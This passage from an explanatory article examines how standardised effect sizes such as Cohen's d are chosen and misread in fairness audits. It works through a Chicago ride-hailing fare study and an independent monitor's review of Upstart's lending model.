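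A fare audit could use the expected cost of providing each ride in the same way. The British insurance study was similar in that it compared policies alike in expected claims cost. But the method requires a measurable objective and a good estimate of it, and an auditor who takes the estimate from the company's own model may repeat that model's errors.

Adjustment also affects d through the SD. If route and time explain 84% of the variance in fares, the SD of what remains is $6 × √0.16, or $2.40. When the two groups take similar routes at similar times, the gap stays at $1.20 and d rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Adjustment can even raise d while shrinking the gap. If it halves the gap to $0.60, dividing by $2.40 gives a d of 0.25, up from 0.20 before adjustment.

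Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, advise that the SD should ideally reflect the natural variation in the outcome, without the reduction from adjusting for other factors. An auditor can follow this advice by dividing the adjusted gap by the SD of actual fares. In the last example, that gives 0.60 / 6, or 0.10, which is half the original d because the adjusted gap is half the original gap.

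### Pooled, comparison-group and whole-population SDs

After choosing the outcome, groups and unit, the auditor can still use an SD other than the pooled one. In 1976, the American education researcher Gene Glass proposed using only the comparison group's SD, which gives the measure now called Glass's delta. The auditor can also ignore the groups and calculate one SD for everyone.

The choice of SD matters little in the fare example. The pooled SD of $6.00 gives a d of 0.20, the first group's SD of $5.50 gives 0.22, and the second group's SD of $6.46 gives 0.19. The differences are much larger when one group's fares vary much more than the other's. If the gap is still $1.20 but the SDs are $3 in the comparison group and $9 in the other, d is 0.40 using the comparison group's SD and 0.13 using the other group's.

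| SD used | Amount | d |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group (Glass's delta) | $3.00 | 0.40 |
| Pooled, 90% of trips in the comparison group | $4.02 | 0.30 |
| Pooled, groups of equal size | $6.71 | 0.18 |
| The other group | $9.00 | 0.13 |

The two pooled rows differ only because of the groups' sizes. An auditor who repeats the audit after the comparison group has grown could report a higher d even if no fare has changed. The usual reason for pooling is that using more data gives a more precise estimate of the SD, but this only helps if the two groups have the same underlying SD. With thousands of trips in each group, precision is rarely a concern.

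Glass's delta has another advantage in an audit. It divides by the comparison group's SD, which irregular charges to the disadvantaged group don't increase. The $24 surcharges in the earlier example reduced d to 0.17, but Glass's delta would have stayed at 0.20. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the comparison group, which is easier when one group has historically received better treatment than when the groups are, say, two age groups.

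An SD for everybody includes the gap itself. Cahan and Gamliel (2011), in *First Among Others?*, distinguish effect sizes that measure a difference against the variation within groups from those that measure it against total variation. The two are easy to convert. Let s be the pooled SD and p one group's share of the cases. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their means:

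s(total)² = s² + p(1 − p) × gap²

Because the gap equals d × s, the right-hand side is s² × (1 + p(1 − p)d²). Dividing the gap by the square root gives

d(total) = d / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

For two groups of equal size, using the total SD changes a d of 0.20 to 0.199, 0.80 to 0.74 and 2.00 to 1.41. d(total) can't exceed 2 for such groups, because a larger gap also increases the total SD. Using the total SD therefore makes a negligible difference for most price gaps but understates extreme ones.

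Group size has little effect on d(total). When d is 0.80, d(total) rises only from 0.74 to 0.78 as one group's share, p, falls from 50% to 10%. Multiplying d(total) by √(p(1 − p)) gives the correlation r, which is much more sensitive to group size. McGrath and Meyer warn in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* that this difference can change a study's conclusions.

The comparison group's unadjusted SD, calculated from individual trips, is a sensible default for most fare audits. It describes how much fares vary for riders whom nobody suspects the company of overcharging. Whichever SD the auditor uses, they should choose it before seeing the results and report its value in dollars.

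### Skewed prices and outliers

The SD is sensitive to extreme values because it squares each distance from the mean. Suppose a clerk omits a decimal point and records one $15.00 fare in the second group as $1,500. With 1,000 trips in that group, this error raises the gap from $1.20 to about $2.70. But it also raises the pooled SD from $6 to about $34, so d falls from 0.20 to 0.08. An auditor who looked only at d would underestimate the disparity.

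Auditors should correct errors like this, but they should not treat genuine high fares as errors. Deleting every fare above $40 as an outlier may remove the $24 surcharges and the disparity they cause. Deleting outliers also reduces the SD, which raises d if the gap remains. An auditor who removes any fares should calculate the result with and without them, and report the median, which a few extreme fares barely affect.

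Cahan and Gamliel suggest replacing the SD with the average difference between two cases from the same group, which involves no squaring. If fares are normally distributed with an SD of $6, two trips from the same group differ by $6.77 on average, and the $1.20 gap is 0.18 times that. The average difference is easier to explain to riders than an SD, but dividing by it doesn't give Cohen's d, and the two scales aren't interchangeable.

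### The case against standardised effects

Some statisticians conclude from such examples that researchers should rarely standardise. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) made this case in epidemiology, in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. The central objection is that standardising mixes up the strength of a relationship with the amount of variation in a particular sample, as the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* explains. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* quotes an earlier critic, the statistician John Tukey, who in 1969 could think of "only bad reasons" for preferring correlations to results in original units.

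Baguley argues that a raw difference is more robust, easier to understand and less prone to calculation errors than a standardized one. He cites an experiment on how much longer people take to respond to a sound they have just ignored. The delay was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones. But older adults' response times varied more, so their d was 0.58, against 0.83 for younger adults. Someone comparing only the d values would have concluded that the effect was weaker in older adults.

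A regulator ranking ride-hailing companies could make the same mistake. A company with a gap of $2 and an SD of $10 has a d of 0.20. A competitor with a gap of $1 and an SD of $2.50 has a d of 0.40, so it would look twice as bad even though its gap is half as large. Simpson makes this objection to league tables of teaching methods, including one that the British government has recommended to schools. Researchers can use narrow samples and long, closely targeted tests to study feedback to pupils, but this is harder to do for a longer school day. The tables may therefore rank methods by how easy they are to study. Simpson suggests that "effect clarity" would be a better name than "effect size".

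The main reply is that some comparisons are impossible without a common scale. *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”* (2025), a critical primer on trials of psychotherapy for depression, still calls standardising essential for combining trials that use different questionnaires. Baguley also accepts standardising when similar effects are measured in different units, but advises looking first for another shared scale, such as financial cost. A price auditor can often do this by converting currencies or expressing each gap as a percentage of the average price.

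There is also empirical evidence against rejecting standardisation everywhere. *Which is more generalizable, powerful and interpretable in meta-analyses* compared raw and standardised differences in medical research, and found that standardised results carried over better from one trial to another, despite the variation in SDs. This finding is less relevant to an audit, which has to establish what a particular company charged, not predict the result of another trial. The paper also warns about unusually small or large SDs.

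Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, gives a more practical defence of effect sizes in education. In randomised trials that used standardised achievement tests, 36% of effects were below 0.05 SDs, so a policymaker who dismissed every "small" effect would reject worthwhile improvements. The argument works because the studies have similar outcomes and because bigger gains are harder to achieve. The second reason doesn't apply to price gaps.

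Others keep d but try to keep the SD constant. *Synthesis of depression outcomes reported on different scales* describes using one SD for every trial that uses the same questionnaire, ideally taken from a large, representative population. An auditor who checks the same city each year could divide every gap by the SD from the first year. Then d would change only when the gap changed, although the dollar figures would show this equally well.

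Jung and Aloe instead recalculate d with several plausible SDs. They divide each study's SD by its mean to get its relative spread, then find the lower quartile, median and upper quartile across studies. They multiply each study's mean by these three values to get three SDs. If the values were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 for fares in a group of cities, the SDs for a city with an average fare of $15.60 would be $4.68, $6.24 and $7.80. The $1.20 gap would then give a d of 0.26, 0.19 or 0.15. If an auditor's conclusion holds with only one of these SDs, it depends on the choice of SD as well as on the fares.

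### How to spot a badly chosen SD

A reader can recover the SD by dividing the raw gap by d. If a report gives a gap of $1.20 and a d of 0.80, the SD is $1.50. The reader can then compare this SD with the spread of ordinary fares. If fares were normally distributed, about 80% of trips would cost within 1.3 SDs of the average, or about $2. Few cities have fares that uniform, so the auditor probably calculated the SD from neighbourhood averages or from the variation left after adjustment.

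An SD that is too large suggests that the data include recording errors or a different kind of trip, such as airport journeys. An extremely large d probably means that the auditor divided the gap by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the gap, instead of by the SD of fares. In the fare example, the standard error is $0.27, and dividing the gap by it gives the t statistic of 4.5 rather than d.

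The number of rows is another clue. If a company provided two million trips but the analysis has 77 rows, the rows are probably areas. If the gap falls after adjustment while d rises, the auditor has almost certainly changed the SD between the two calculations. When a report gives d but neither the raw gap nor the SD, readers can't do most of these checks and should ask the auditor for both figures.

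## A published case: ride-hailing fares in Chicago

In 2021 Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan published a study that used Cohen's d to measure how ride-hailing fares in Chicago varied with neighbourhood demographics. They found higher fares per mile in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty, more college-educated residents and fewer people over 40. The d values are easy to misread because they describe neighbourhood averages, not individual trips, and each one combines the results of many different cut-offs.

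### The trips and the neighbourhoods

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to disclose their fares, and the city publishes the records. Pandey and Caliskan started with 100.7 million trips taken between November 2018 and September 2019. They removed shared trips, in which strangers split a car, and trips with missing data, which left about 68 million. To protect privacy, the city omits all rider details and rounds times to the nearest 15 minutes and fares to the nearest $2.50. Rounding can shift a fare by up to $1.25, which is a lot for a one-mile trip, but these errors should largely cancel out in an average of thousands of trips.

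The exclusions removed about a third of all trips, probably unevenly across the city. Vice, citing a Reuters analysis, reported that most shared-ride bookings came from low-income, predominantly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. The study therefore leaves out an option that those neighbourhoods used heavily, and its results apply only to the price of riding alone. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing for Equitable Policy Making* (Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi, 2023) points out that the city also withholds locations outside its limits, so dropping incomplete records would also remove trips to and from the suburbs.

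Pandey and Caliskan took demographic data from the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey that covers census tracts of about 1,200 to 8,000 people. They calculated the average fare per mile for trips that began in each tract and, separately, for trips that ended there. This reduced 68 million trips to 1,159 rows. Every tract counts equally regardless of how many trips it had, and only 14% of the trips were in majority non-white neighbourhoods.

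### One value from many splits

Instead of choosing a single cut-off, Pandey and Caliskan tried cut-offs along the whole scale. At a threshold of 20%, for example, they compared tracts where less than 20% of residents were non-white with all the others. They repeated this from the lowest share in the city to the highest. At each threshold t,

d(t) = (mean of tracts below t − mean of tracts above t) / s

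where the means are of tract averages and s is the SD of those averages across all tracts. They preferred this to a correlation because it shows where on the scale a gap occurs, and because it doesn't assume that fares change in a straight line or always in the same direction.

They then combined the values into a weighted average:

combined d = sum of (w(t) × d(t)) / sum of w(t)

w(t) = 1 / (V + v(t))

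Here v(t) is the sampling variance of a single d, roughly 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ for groups of n₁ and n₂ tracts, and V is the variance of the d values across thresholds. The printed formula for v(t) uses d where the standard version uses d², but the difference is negligible with so many tracts. The weights come from random-effects meta-analysis, a method for pooling studies whose true effects may differ. Pandey and Caliskan chose it because the groups change size as the threshold moves, which makes some values of d more precise than others.

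The researchers used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a result. They selected tracts at random 1,000 times, calculated the combined d each time and counted how often it exceeded the real value. For a negative d, "exceeded" has to mean further below zero. With 1,000 repetitions, the test cannot reliably distinguish p-values much below 0.001.

### The results

Because of the order of subtraction, a negative d means that fares per mile were higher where the group made up more of the population.

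| Residents counted in the share | Combined d, pickups | Combined d, dropoffs | Where fares per mile were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not white | −0.22 | −0.32 | Where the share was higher |
| Below the poverty line | −0.19 | −0.28 | Where the share was higher |
| Over 40 | 0.66 | 0.69 | Where the share was lower |
| High school education or less | 0.24 | 0.15 | Where the share was lower |

The paper's introduction gives one value for each characteristic: −0.32, −0.28, 0.69 and 0.24. The first three come from the dropoff column and the last from the pickup column, in each case the larger of the two values. All four associations were statistically significant. A reader who saw only these four numbers could assume they describe the same trips, and would not learn that the values for race and poverty were about a third smaller for pickups.

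By the conventions that Pandey and Caliskan cite, the race and poverty values are small and the age values are medium. The strongest pattern in the data therefore concerned age, although race received most of the attention. Pandey and Caliskan found no significant association between fares and the share of residents who weren't US citizens. Because survey estimates for a single tract have wide margins of error, the researchers also repeated the calculations with the lowest and highest plausible share for each tract.

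Pandey and Caliskan used taxis as a comparison because they charge a fixed tariff. The raw taxi records listed more than 1,000 trips at over $1,000 a mile, with the highest at about $90,000 a mile. They used a statistical model to remove anomalous trips, which left 10.3 million trips in 820 tracts and a maximum of $17 a mile. They found no significant association between taxi fares and any of the demographic characteristics for pickups, but fares per mile were lower for dropoffs in neighbourhoods with older residents, less education or cheaper homes.

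The study's best evidence that dynamic pricing contributed to the racial pattern in ride-hailing fares is that taxi fares showed no such pattern. But this test is indirect. A result that is significant for one service and not for the other doesn't establish that the two differ, particularly when the taxi data cover fewer tracts and trips. Fares per mile can also vary with demographics without a pricing algorithm. For dropoffs, they were more strongly associated with education in taxis, which charge a fixed tariff, than in ride-hailing.

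### What a combined d of −0.32 supports

These calculations use the SD of tract averages, so the same gap would give a d closer to zero across individual trips. If a tenth of the variance in fares per mile lay between tracts, for instance, −0.32 would shrink to about −0.10. The two groups of tracts also overlap heavily. For a single split with a d of −0.32 and normally distributed averages, a random tract from the more expensive group would have a higher average than a random tract from the other group 59% of the time.

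The −0.32, however, combines the results of splits at many thresholds. In the chart that Pandey and Caliskan use to explain their method, d for the non-white share is about −1.10 at a threshold of 5%, −0.30 at 20% and −0.15 at 60%. If fares rose in a straight line with the non-white share and tracts were spread evenly along the scale, d would be the same at every threshold. Instead, fares per mile were apparently much lower in a few almost entirely white tracts than elsewhere, while majority white and majority non-white tracts differed only modestly. This pattern justifies using many thresholds, but it can't be seen in the combined value.

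For poverty, even the direction of the disparity depends on the threshold. Tracts with less poverty had higher fares than the rest at thresholds below about 15%, but lower fares at higher thresholds. The education values also change sign, at a threshold of about 70%. A combined d of −0.28 or 0.24 therefore averages positive and negative values.

The weight of each threshold depends heavily on V. Suppose the d values have an SD of 0.20, so that V is 0.04. A split of the 1,159 tracts into equal halves then has a weight of 23, and a split with only 58 tracts on one side has a weight of 17, about three-quarters as much. Without V, the uneven split would have only about a fifth of the even split's weight. The combined value is therefore close to a plain average across thresholds, and extreme cut-offs that separate a few tracts from the rest of the city can change it a lot.

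In an ordinary meta-analysis, V describes differences between separate studies of separate people, but here every "study" uses the same tracts. If 12 tracts lie between 50% and 51% non-white, moving the threshold from 50% to 51% reassigns those 12 and leaves the other 1,147 in the same groups. The two d values are therefore nearly identical, and treating them as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Pandey and Caliskan avoided this error by using a permutation test for significance instead of the meta-analysis formula. But selecting tracts at random ignores geography. Adjacent tracts tend to have similar residents and fares, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated tracts would, and the p-values may be too low.

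Trip length is another difficulty, because ride-hailing fares usually include a fixed charge, which makes short trips more expensive per mile. Long trips could explain some or all of the low per-mile fares in the whitest tracts, and the d values can't rule this out.

The paper's appendix charts the average fare per mile, in dollars, on both sides of every threshold. It explains one example in words, in which pickups cost about $3.00 a mile in tracts where less than 20% of residents were over 40, and about $2.50 elsewhere. That 50-cent gap is easier to understand than the combined d of 0.66. But the example concerns age, and the paper gives no dollar amount for the combined value of any characteristic. If tract averages had an SD of 50 cents a mile, −0.32 would correspond to 16 cents a mile, but if the SD were $1.50, it would be 48 cents. Readers can't work out from −0.32 alone how much more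 a trip to a mostly non-white neighbourhood cost, or whether the total fare was higher at all.

The study also doesn't show that non-white riders paid more than white riders. The records have no information about riders, and Pandey and Caliskan acknowledge that a rider's characteristics can't be inferred from the neighbourhood. In the averages for dropoffs, a white visitor's trip to a mostly Black neighbourhood counts towards that neighbourhood, and a Black resident's trip from there to downtown counts towards downtown.

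### Supply, demand and trip time

Ride-hailing companies raise prices when riders outnumber available drivers, a practice known as surge pricing. Pandey and Caliskan estimated demand from the number of pickups and dropoffs per square metre. Across the city, fares per mile were higher where trips were more frequent, as expected under surge pricing. Higher demand could explain the higher fares in young and college-educated neighbourhoods, where people use ride-hailing more.

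Demand, as measured by the number of trips, doesn't account for the pattern by race and poverty. Neighbourhoods with more non-white or poor residents had fewer trips but higher fares per mile. Pandey and Caliskan suggest that drivers may be scarce there. Fares were higher where there was more crime, with correlations of 0.47 for pickups and 0.49 for dropoffs, and drivers may avoid such areas out of fear or prejudice. An anonymous driver also told them that prices surged in low-income areas after Uber offered bonuses for driving elsewhere. These explanations remain hypotheses, because the companies don't publish the number of available drivers, the areas under surge pricing or the number of unanswered requests. Completed trips are also an imperfect measure of demand, because high fares and driver shortages reduce their number.

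A simpler explanation is that trips in non-white and poor neighbourhoods took longer per mile, and companies charge for time as well as distance. Suppose a company charges $2 plus $1 a mile and 30 cents a minute. A five-mile trip costs $11.50, or $2.30 a mile, if each mile takes three minutes, and $13.00, or $2.60 a mile, if each mile takes four. The slower trip costs 13% more per mile under the same tariff. Pandey and Caliskan could have tested this explanation, because they measured trip times. They accept that longer times may explain the higher fares, but they didn't adjust the fare gap for trip time.

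They had reason to consider the unadjusted result because residents, they write, "have no control over demand, supply, or trip duration" but still pay for all three. Adjusting for slow traffic would leave out part of what it costs to live in a neighbourhood. The adjustment is essential for judging the pricing algorithm, however, because charging for a driver's time is an ordinary business practice.

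The paper moves between these aims. It defines bias as any difference in fares associated with a neighbourhood's demographics, and the study found bias in that sense. The conclusion also attributes the pattern to algorithms that learn from how people in different neighbourhoods use the service, but the data don't show this learning. It describes the result as disparate impact, although the study didn't examine whether the pricing had a business justification.

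### How the press reported it

Most of the coverage appeared in June 2020, when Pandey and Caliskan released an early version of the paper that differed from the published one. VentureBeat reported an association with race only for dropoffs and gave the method a different name, Iterative Effect-Size Bias. The published paper also reports higher fares for pickups in non-white neighbourhoods.

In the *New Scientist* article *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas*, Lu (2020) quoted Caliskan as saying that anyone going to a neighbourhood with a large African-American population is "going to pay a higher fare price". The study supports a weaker claim. It measured the non-white share, not the Black share, and found a difference in average fares per mile, though fares overlapped widely between neighbourhoods. Lu also wrote that prices per mile were higher in areas with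 cheaper homes and less education, but the paper found the reverse. The mistake is easy to make because the sign of d depends on the order of subtraction and the variable is the share of people *without* a college education.

Salon (2020) got the direction of the difference for education right. Block Club Chicago (2020), a local news site, spoke to a rider who paid $20 to $30 even for short work trips to the West and South Sides, but about $12 for trips near home on the North Side. The four articles gave no other fares. None of the articles reported the size of the average difference, in dollars or in SDs, so readers could not tell whether it was a few cents or several dollars.

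Uber said the study might have overlooked relevant factors such as land use, the purpose of a trip and the time of day. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to infer a cause, and the time of day was available in the data. Lyft told Salon that the analysis was "deeply flawed" because it lacked riders' demographics, and that race played no part in its prices. The missing demographics do limit what the study can show about individuals, but prices can differ by neighbourhood even when race is not an input. In response, Pandey and Caliskan told Block Club Chicago that their findings gave no direct insight into causes but did "precisely quantify the unintentional disparate impact". However, a combined d without a dollar amount is hard to call precise in any way that would help a rider or a regulator.

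### Later studies of ride-hailing fares

Saxena and colleagues later treated the result as settled, citing it as evidence that ride-hailing prices disadvantage some neighbourhoods and proposing discounts for trips to and from areas with many low-income and minority households. To measure bias themselves, they compare the number of rides people take and how affordable those rides are. They don't estimate how much more a comparable trip costs in a disadvantaged area, which a government would need to know to set a discount that cancels the difference.

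A second analysis of the Chicago records found a similar income disparity. In *If I Tap It, Will They Come*, Caliskan and Kaplan (2022) examined 73.2 million trips from November 2018 to June 2019 and concluded that low-income neighbourhoods paid more than high-income ones. Their summary gives no amounts. Because the trips overlap with those in the earlier study, the agreement is weaker support than a similar result from another city would be.

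Using a different measure can reverse the apparent disparity. In *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared what passengers in different parts of Chicago paid per hour of driving, including tips and other charges. In 2019, trips in the central region cost about $60 an hour, 7–13% more than in the cheapest region, the Northwest Side. By 2023, they cost $95 to $98 an hour, 30–40% more than on the Far Southwest Side, which was among the cheapest areas at $70 to $73. Hourly costs that year were also low on the South Side and Far Southeast Side.

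Many of the non-white and high-poverty neighbourhoods that Pandey and Caliskan found expensive per mile are in the south of the city. The two studies don't cover exactly the same regions and years, but both results could be correct. In the tariff example above, the slower trip costs 13% more per mile than the faster one but 15% less per hour ($39 compared with $46). Dang and colleagues were concerned with drivers, for whom a low hourly figure is bad. Under the same tariff, slow traffic can raise what riders pay per mile and lower what drivers earn per hour.

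Neither measure compares similar trips. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) comes closer by using statistical models to estimate what each Chicago taxi trip would have cost with a ride-hailing company, given its length and duration. For about 15% of trips, the range of likely ride-hailing fares lay entirely below the taxi fare, and for about 1% it lay entirely above. For the remaining 84%, the models showed no clear difference. The paper compares services rather than groups of neighbourhoods, but an auditor could use the same approach to estimate what a trip from one neighbourhood would have cost if it had started in another.

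Tax changes offer another way to separate causes. In January 2020 Chicago raised its tax on ride-hailing trips from $0.72 to $3.00 for trips that started or ended downtown, and to $1.25 for the rest. Leccese (2022), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Congestion Taxes*, used this increase to study how such taxes affect prices and travel in neighbourhoods where different racial groups live. Because the amounts and the date are known, a researcher can compare fares before and after the increase. This comparison measures the effect of the tax, not the effect of the companies' algorithms.

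More recent work has compared individual customers rather than neighbourhoods. *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), an investigation by the American organisation Consumer Reports, found that Uber and Lyft offered different people very different prices for the same rides. According to Viviani (2026), in *Same rides, different prices*, this happened even when people ordered at the same time. This kind of test removes the effects of distance, traffic and time of day, which the Chicago study couldn't do. Differences between individuals are not necessarily differences between demographic groups, but neighbourhood averages can't show whether a company charges two neighbours different fares for the same trip.

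Huang and Hooker examined car insurance premiums quoted by 34 insurers in Illinois, and estimated that customers in minority postcodes paid $34 to $158 a year more than customers of comparable risk in white ones. A similar analysis of Chicago fares would compare trips alike in distance, duration and hour, and report the difference in dollars per trip. It wouldn't need the ride-hailing companies' cooperation, because the city's trip records and Pandey and Caliskan's code are public.

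## The 0.30 threshold in consumer lending

Pandey and Caliskan left readers to judge whether a d of −0.32 was large enough to matter. Many US lenders set a threshold in advance and act only on gaps that exceed it. For interest rates, the threshold is often 0.30. A three-year review of Upstart, an online lending platform, gives a rare public account of how this threshold works in practice.

### Measures for approvals and interest rates

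For yes-or-no decisions, lenders use the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is the ratio of two groups' approval rates. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants, the AIR is 0.85. For interest rates and credit limits, lenders use the standardized mean difference (SMD), which is their name for Cohen's d. According to Relman Colfax, they also use it for risk scores that they combine with other information before deciding. Relman Colfax divides by the standard deviation of all applicants instead of the pooled standard deviation, but this makes little difference near the threshold. An SMD of 0.300 calculated with the pooled standard deviation would be at least 0.297 with Relman Colfax's method.

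Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) gave machine-learning developers a worked example of both measures in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*. The paper was a collaboration between the software company H2O.ai and BLDS, Bernard Siskin's consultancy, and it cites both Cohen's handbook and *A Power Primer*. The researchers used US mortgage records to train two models, one based on decision trees and the other a neural network, to predict which loans would be high-priced.

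| Model | Groups compared | AIR | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Black and white borrowers | 0.776 | 0.628 |
| Neural network | Black and white borrowers | 0.743 | 0.621 |
| Decision trees | Women and men | 0.948 | 0.084 |
| Neural network | Women and men | 0.955 | 0.105 |

Under Cohen's conventions, the racial gaps are medium and the gaps between women and men fall below the threshold for small. The AIR and the SMD rank the two models' fairness differently. For Black borrowers, the neural network has the worse AIR and the slightly better SMD, while for women it has the better AIR and the worse SMD. This can happen because the AIR depends only on how many people fall on each side of a cut-off, whereas the SMD depends on everyone's score.

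The summary of the paper on H2O.ai's website, *Summary of a Responsible Machine Learning Workflow*, gives the AIRs but leaves out the SMDs. It gives developers no numerical cut-off for an acceptable gap on either measure, only the guidance that an AIR "significantly below 1.0" indicates a less fair model.

### How the Upstart review began

Upstart uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks, and its model considers applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights group, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

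Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' income. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges serving minority students had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model and said it did not know whether the earlier version would have produced different results.

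The model first predicts the chance that an applicant will default or repay early. Pricing software then turns the prediction into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan. The system offers the loan if the APR is below the lender's maximum and otherwise rejects the applicant. A rejection therefore means the applicant's APR was too high for every eligible lender.

### What the monitor found

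Relman Colfax examined applicants from the first quarter of 2021. It set the same loan amount and repayment period for everyone, so that differences in their requests could not affect the comparison. It also applied the rules of a single lender, the one with the highest maximum APR on the platform.

A gap led to further action only if it was both statistically and practically significant. Relman Colfax used the usual 5% criterion for statistical significance. It counted an APR gap as practically significant if the SMD was above 0.30, and an approval gap if the AIR was below 0.90.

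| Outcome | Groups with an adverse gap | Groups beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Black and female applicants | Black applicants |
| APR | Black, Hispanic and female applicants | None |
| Predicted risk of default | Black, Hispanic and female applicants | None |

The approval gap for Black applicants triggered a search for a less discriminatory model, but the APR gaps led to no follow-up. When Relman Colfax repeated the analysis with data from the third quarter of 2021, the approval gap for Black applicants was again beyond the threshold, and so was the gap in their risk scores.

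The public reports don't give the SMDs, the SD of the APRs, or the gaps in percentage points, so nobody outside the review can work out what the gaps cost borrowers. In 2022 Relman Colfax described the APR gaps as "well under" 0.30, which could mean 0.05 or 0.20.

Testing prices and approvals separately can also make a disparity look smaller. Relman Colfax notes that a lender with a low maximum APR may have a larger approval gap and a smaller pricing gap, because it rejects the applicants whom another lender would charge the most. When the firm compared alternative models in 2022, it calculated APR gaps only for applicants whom both models would approve.

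Suppose APRs in two groups are normally distributed, with means of 20% and 22% and an SD of 6 percentage points in each. The SMD is 0.33, which is above the threshold. If the lender rejects everyone with an APR above 28%, it approves 91% of the first group and 84% of the second, an AIR of 0.93. Among approved applicants, the gap falls from 2.0 points to 1.4 and the SMD falls to 0.27. Neither the pricing gap nor the approval gap now counts as practically significant, although the model's APR for every applicant is unchanged.

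### The search for a fairer model

To find an alternative, the monitor's team retrained Upstart's model with many combinations of variables and settings. Model 2 and Model 4 are two examples of the resulting models.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points on Upstart's own measure | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in the number of accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
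| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the AIR for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised it to at least 0.90 for every group. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing predictions are exactly right, which Relman Colfax knew to be false.

Relman Colfax favoured Model 2. The error of Upstart's own model could easily vary by 10 points from one test set to another, so an increase of 4.8 points might make no difference in practice. In a separate test, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to develop it, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. Relman Colfax was cautious about this result because some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of variables.

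Upstart replaced its model before Relman Colfax finished its work, so the firm recommended its method rather than Model 2. Upstart objected that the method would make its predictions unacceptably inaccurate. It preferred to test two models on the same data and measure the difference between them directly. This detects a loss of accuracy more precisely, but Relman Colfax was asking whether the loss was large enough to matter. The two sides never resolved this dispute, which was again about practical significance.

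Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold for approvals. But Relman Colfax reported in 2024 that, because of operating costs, the company planned to use its newest technique for reducing disparities only when the AIR was below 0.80. For an AIR between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use a more traditional search.

Model 2 and Model 4 also reduced the APR gap for Black borrowers, so the company could reduce at least some gaps below 0.30. If the approval gap had been slightly smaller, Relman Colfax's rules wouldn't have required a search, and nobody would have learned that the APR gap could be reduced.

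### From "some disparities" to "no disparities"

In November 2021 Relman Colfax wrote that Black, Hispanic and female applicants "experienced some APR disparities", none of them above 0.30. On the same day, a joint announcement by LDF, Upstart and the Student Borrower Protection Center listed "No significant price disparities exist for any protected class groups" among the key findings (LDF, 2021).

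That sentence is accurate if "significant" means practically significant. But the next finding on the list concerns "statistically significant" approval disparities, so a reader would naturally take the word the same way in both. Relman Colfax didn't report whether the APR gaps were statistically significant. It had data on 567,000 applicants from that quarter, and in a sample that large even a very small gap is usually statistically significant. The announcement also said the result suggested that protected groups had not received unfair pricing offers, but comparing averages with a threshold can't establish that.

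In March 2024, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) dropped the word "significant" and stated that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". In the same announcement, Upstart's head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, welcomed confirmation that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". But Relman Colfax wrote in a footnote to its final report, published that day, that it had "identified" some APR disparities for the same three groups, and that they "did not warrant further review".

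The company had an interest in the shorter version, but the Student Borrower Protection Center, whose complaint had led to the review, used it too. A threshold makes this simplification easy because it turns a measurement into a pass or a fail. An accurate summary would be only a few words longer: "Black, Hispanic and female applicants were offered higher average APRs, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold."

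### What a gap of 0.30 can cost

Upstart's figures are confidential, so this example is hypothetical. If APRs have an SD of 6 percentage points, an SMD of 0.30 is a gap of 1.8 points. Someone who borrows $10,000 for five years at 20% repays about $265 a month. At 21.8%, the payment is about $275, which adds about $600 over the life of the loan.

The threshold allows a larger gap when APRs are more spread out and a smaller one when they are less so. The table below again uses a $10,000 five-year loan and a starting rate of 20%.

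| SD of APRs | Gap at an SMD of 0.30 | Extra cost per month | Extra cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.9 points | $5 | $302 |
| 6 points | 1.8 points | $10 | $607 |
| 10 points | 3.0 points | $17 | $1,018 |

The threshold therefore gives customers less protection when a lender's rates vary widely. Such a lender can charge one group over $1,000 more per loan, on average, without exceeding the threshold, while a lender with more uniform rates would exceed it at a difference of about $300.

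Relman Colfax didn't adjust for credit risk at this stage, so differences in risk could explain some or all of such a gap. But the threshold is for deciding whether to look for a fairer model, and a $600 gap on a $10,000 loan seems a good enough reason to do so.

### The case for having a threshold

Relman Colfax defends using a threshold on two grounds. The first is that it helps companies and regulators set priorities. With enough applicants, nearly every model will show a statistically significant gap for some group, and each search for an alternative takes time and money.

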